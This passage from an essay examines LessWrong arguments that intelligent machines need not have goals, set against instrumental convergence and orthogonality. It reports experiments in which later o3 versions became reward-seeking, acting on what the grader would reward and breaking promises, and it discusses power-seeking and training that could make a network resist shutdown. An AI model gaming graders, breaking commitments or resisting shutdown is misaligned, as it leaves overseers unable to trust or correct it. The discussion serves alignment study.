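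The results support Cannell's argument somewhat better. The tendency arose through training, without anyone writing it in, and it led the late version to break promises that its developers would have wanted it to keep. The experiments did not test Cannell's examples of simple goals, which were knowledge and freedom of action, so they support the general warning about such goals more than the particular predictions.

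A reward-seeker that believed its grader rewarded paperclips above everything else would behave much like a paperclip maximizer for as long as it held that belief. It would stop if a speaker it trusted convinced it that the grader now rewarded stopping. entirelyuseless predicted that the machine would stop, but this one wouldn't do so because stopping was good. It is harder to say whether such a machine would have a final goal. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it pursues approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and they allow that the same model may think about graders in coding tasks and ignore them in ordinary conversation.

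## Does greater intelligence give a machine a goal at all?

In both 2015 arguments, entirelyuseless assumed that an intelligent machine would pursue some goal and disputed only which goal. In another comment, entirelyuseless2, possibly the same person, doubted that it would try very hard to achieve any goal. The argument comes only from LessWrong comments, not from the personal blog of the same name.

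### Computers that sit and compute

The comment appears under *Against Instrumental Convergence*, a LessWrong post. Instrumental convergence is the idea that intelligent agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. Bostrom defends it in the same paper as the orthogonality thesis. According to the orthogonality thesis, a brilliant machine could have making paperclips as its only final goal, and instrumental convergence explains why it would then seek power stations as a means to that goal.

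The post argued that this reasoning wrongly assumes that agents must have goals. It said that if people searched all possible programs for one that could run a paperclip factory, they would mostly find programs that ran it only just well enough to pass the test. With nothing left to do, such a program might shut down or run in an empty loop. The post's author had not verified these claims and called the post a rationalization of their doubts about the threat from AI.

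entirelyuseless2 thought the post was basically right but noticed that it gave no argument that most minds would behave this way, so they supplied one. A utility function, they wrote, just means "what the thing does in all situations", and the thing need not be trying to maximize anything. In most situations computers compute, and do not try to do anything in particular in the world. Making them more intelligent would not necessarily change that much. Most people are weakly motivated too, and such drive as they have comes mostly from desires that evolution gave them. AIs will not have that evolution, so they will be even more weakly motivated than people, "assuming a random design".

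The remark about utility functions is sound. Anyone can write a function that gives 1 to whatever an object does and 0 to everything else, and a stone maximizes such a function by lying still. As the post pointed out, a function like this is as complex as the agent it describes, so no simple conclusion follows from its existence. To predict that a machine will take over power stations, we need something like a count of paperclips, from which we can infer what the machine would pursue in situations where nobody has yet seen it. So it is a mistake to argue that every agent seeks power because every agent has a utility function and utility maximizers seek power.

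The step from present computers to more intelligent ones is weaker. A reply to the comment warned against using intuitions about the programs on one's own computer to judge what a random search would find. People wrote those programs to wait for instructions, and a word processor that sent letters by itself would not sell. The post's author admitted that they had struggled to find any rigorous argument either, and suggested that Rice's theorem might be relevant. By this theorem, no single method can tell, for every program, whether it has a given kind of behaviour. There is therefore no general test for ambition in programs, but the theorem doesn't establish how many programs are ambitious.

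The argument also fits poorly with the claim that the orthogonality thesis is false in practice. If a computer could become far more intelligent and still have almost no goals, intelligence and goals would vary separately, much as Bostrom says they can. If the argument is right, people are less likely to create a paperclip maximizer by accident, which is part of what entirelyuseless had in mind. But it is a much stronger objection to instrumental convergence than to orthogonality.

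The claim that drive comes from evolution and not from intelligence also makes the trusted-speaker argument harder to defend, because it leaves unclear why an intelligent machine that learned that stopping was good would be moved to stop. A slight push might be enough for a weakly motivated machine, but a paperclip maximizer is not weakly motivated.

### Nobody picks an AI at random

Several people in the discussion of *Against Instrumental Convergence* objected that real AIs are not random programs. One said that any claim about a "random program" is largely meaningless until someone specifies how the program is chosen. The author suggested weighting all programs by length, discarding those that failed a simple test such as classifying pictures of cats, and drawing from the rest.

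The author also used "random" more loosely, for nearly anything that nobody fully intended. If someone picks a random point on a map and then finds the nearest place two kilometres above sea level, the rule fixes the altitude and leaves the rest to chance. The author thought the Go-playing program AlphaZero was random in this sense. Training selected it for winning at Go. A version that happened to try to get more computing power would have gained nothing in simulated games, and would most likely have lost and disappeared.

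Another participant replied that people want AI in order to achieve things, so they will pick programs that are much more likely than average to seek power. The author answered that an AI can do something without having the goal of doing it. Developers use a scoring rule to train a neural network, but the finished network does not contain the rule. Training that included cases where the network was switched off and scored zero would produce a network that resisted being switched off, but the author thought such resistance was unlikely otherwise. A critic pointed out that nobody can guarantee that training leaves such cases out.

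The author is right that a scoring rule does not automatically become the network's goal. But the o3 experiments described earlier suggest that a goal close to the scoring rule can develop, since later versions of the model increasingly acted on predictions of what the grader would reward.

One commenter raised a different objection, based on backchaining, which means starting from a desired outcome and working backwards to the steps that would bring it about. A program that does this can find that power would let it achieve many more outcomes. The commenter expected most competent programs to use backchaining somewhere because it is so useful.

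The post's author replied that a machine could understand that destroying the Earth would yield paperclips and still not do it. They also gave the example of a chess program, which plans how to win but will never try to drug its opponent, because it searches only among chess moves. Someone answered that the program is harmless because its picture of the world contains only chess. That seems to be the important difference. An AI agent that can browse the web and send email has many more kinds of move to search through, so the chess program is weak evidence of how it would behave.

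One commenter objected to the point about evolution, arguing that people want to stay alive because evolution selected for it, and that if many AIs existed, they would face similar selection. Companies already copy the systems that customers like and retire the rest. This favours systems that keep working until they finish the job, though not necessarily ones that want to survive.

### Do people have utility functions?

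entirelyuseless2 also denied that human beings have utility functions, here meaning a consistent ranking of outcomes and not merely a description of behaviour. Someone on LessWrong had proposed that everybody carries a subconscious list of preferences that settles what they do in every situation. entirelyuseless2 answered that there might be a list matching situations to actions, but that it would not express coherent preferences. People sometimes prefer A to B and sometimes B to A, with no coherent reason for the change.

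entirelyuseless2's main argument was about electrons. Even if we say that an electron "prefers" whatever it is about to do, an electron in China has no preference about which comment entirelyuseless2 writes, so it has no coherent preference over all possible things. People are made of such particles and follow physical laws that have no preferences about the world either. From this, entirelyuseless2 concluded that people necessarily lack coherent preferences too.

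This doesn't follow, because a whole can have properties that its parts lack. No electron can play chess, but a computer made partly of electrons can score each position it examines and choose the move that leads to the best one. That argument would also prove that nobody knows Paris is in France, since no electron knows it.

Another problem with the example is that an agent can have no preference between two outcomes and still have a utility function. The function can give both outcomes the same score, so an electron that was indifferent to every comment on LessWrong could still have one. A harder case is an agent that cannot compare two outcomes at all. Suppose someone can't decide between a job in Lisbon and a job in Oslo. If the jobs were exactly tied, an extra $50 a year for the Lisbon job would decide it. For most people it wouldn't, which suggests that they don't have precise scores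 for the two jobs.

The person who had proposed the list replied that a few basic preferences could cover everything. Someone who dislikes spicy food, for example, doesn't need to try every curry to know they won't like it. But a dislike of spicy food doesn't determine whether that person would accept a spicy dinner to please an old friend. The list would also need exact weights for food and friendship, and entirelyuseless2 thought that people invent such weights when they need them.

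They held a similar view of probability. A man who is "about 6 feet tall" has a more exact height that someone could measure, but a person who says the sky is blue has no exact probability in mind and will make up a number if pressed. This account of how people think is believable, and it doesn't depend on electrons.

entirelyuseless2 did think that people could make their preferences less inconsistent, and that they should stay close to normal human preferences while doing so. For that reason they preferred a bounded utility function, one with a highest possible score, to an unbounded one. Suppose a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to create a trillion trillion happy lives in return. If you give the promise a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true and value each life equally without limit, the offer is worth a trillion lives to you, and you should hand over the wallet. With a bounded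 function, the value of extra lives eventually levels off, and you can refuse. entirelyuseless2 called agreeing to such a deal insane.

The usual paperclip maximizer has an unbounded utility function, so a clever speaker might exploit it in the same way. Bounding the function would not make the machine safe, because a machine whose goal was only a million paperclips could still use a great deal of steel and electricity to make sure it had counted them correctly.

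### Dangerous without being consistent

If AIs were as inconsistent as people, one common argument for expecting disaster would be weaker. *AI Impacts' Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* observes that a system can tend to bring about an outcome in a range of circumstances without taking every effective opportunity. Only a coherent agent, which judges everything by the same standard, must take every such opportunity. A machine that usually made paperclips might pass up the chance to take over a steelworks, just as people who like money pass up many chances to earn more.

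But a machine could do enormous harm without taking every opportunity. European explorers came across Steller's sea cow, a huge relative of the manatee, in 1741. Hunters had wiped it out by about 1768, because they wanted meat often enough and the sea cows could not get away. On entirelyuseless2's account, none of these hunters had a utility function.

In another LessWrong comment, whose author is unconfirmed, the commenter treated single-mindedness as a lack of intelligence and called doing everything for the sake of one thing the behaviour of "an idiotic fanatic". The commenter argued that an intelligent being understands goals in general and so sees that nothing forces it to pursue any particular one. When someone asked what would then guide its choice among goals, the commenter answered that there could be many causes, such as hearing from a trusted person that something was good.

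Such a machine would be as vulnerable to a dishonest adviser as the one in the trusted-speaker argument. Also, realizing that nothing forces you to pursue a goal doesn't give you a reason to drop it. Parents can understand that other people care more about other children and still care most about their own.

### Agents that do paid work

Present AI systems do much more than sit and compute. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort.

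entirelyuseless2's comment therefore looks wrong as a forecast about the AIs people would build. It assumed a random design, but developers don't choose designs at random. They train agents to finish tasks because customers pay for finished work, and an agent that did nothing but compute would fail every project on the index.

The figures do not show that intelligence creates goals, though. The index measures whether an agent can complete a project, and an agent that fails may have tried hard but lacked the skill. The low score in 2025 and the rise since then therefore do not show how motivated the agents were. The agents also received their projects from people, so none of them had to want freelance work and go looking for it.

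To separate the effects of intelligence from those of training, we would need to compare machines that differ in intelligence but that nobody has trained to act. Language models come close after their first stage of training, when they have learned only to predict text. Larger models generally predict text better, but that alone does not make them start projects, and they produce nothing without input. This is roughly what entirelyuseless2 expected.

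However, a model that predicts text well can also predict what an ambitious person would do next. If someone connects it to a web browser and asks it to continue that person's story, its predictions can become actions. The ambition doesn't come from the model's intelligence, but that intelligence makes the ambition more effective. Once developers have trained a model to follow instructions, a user can give it a goal just by typing it.
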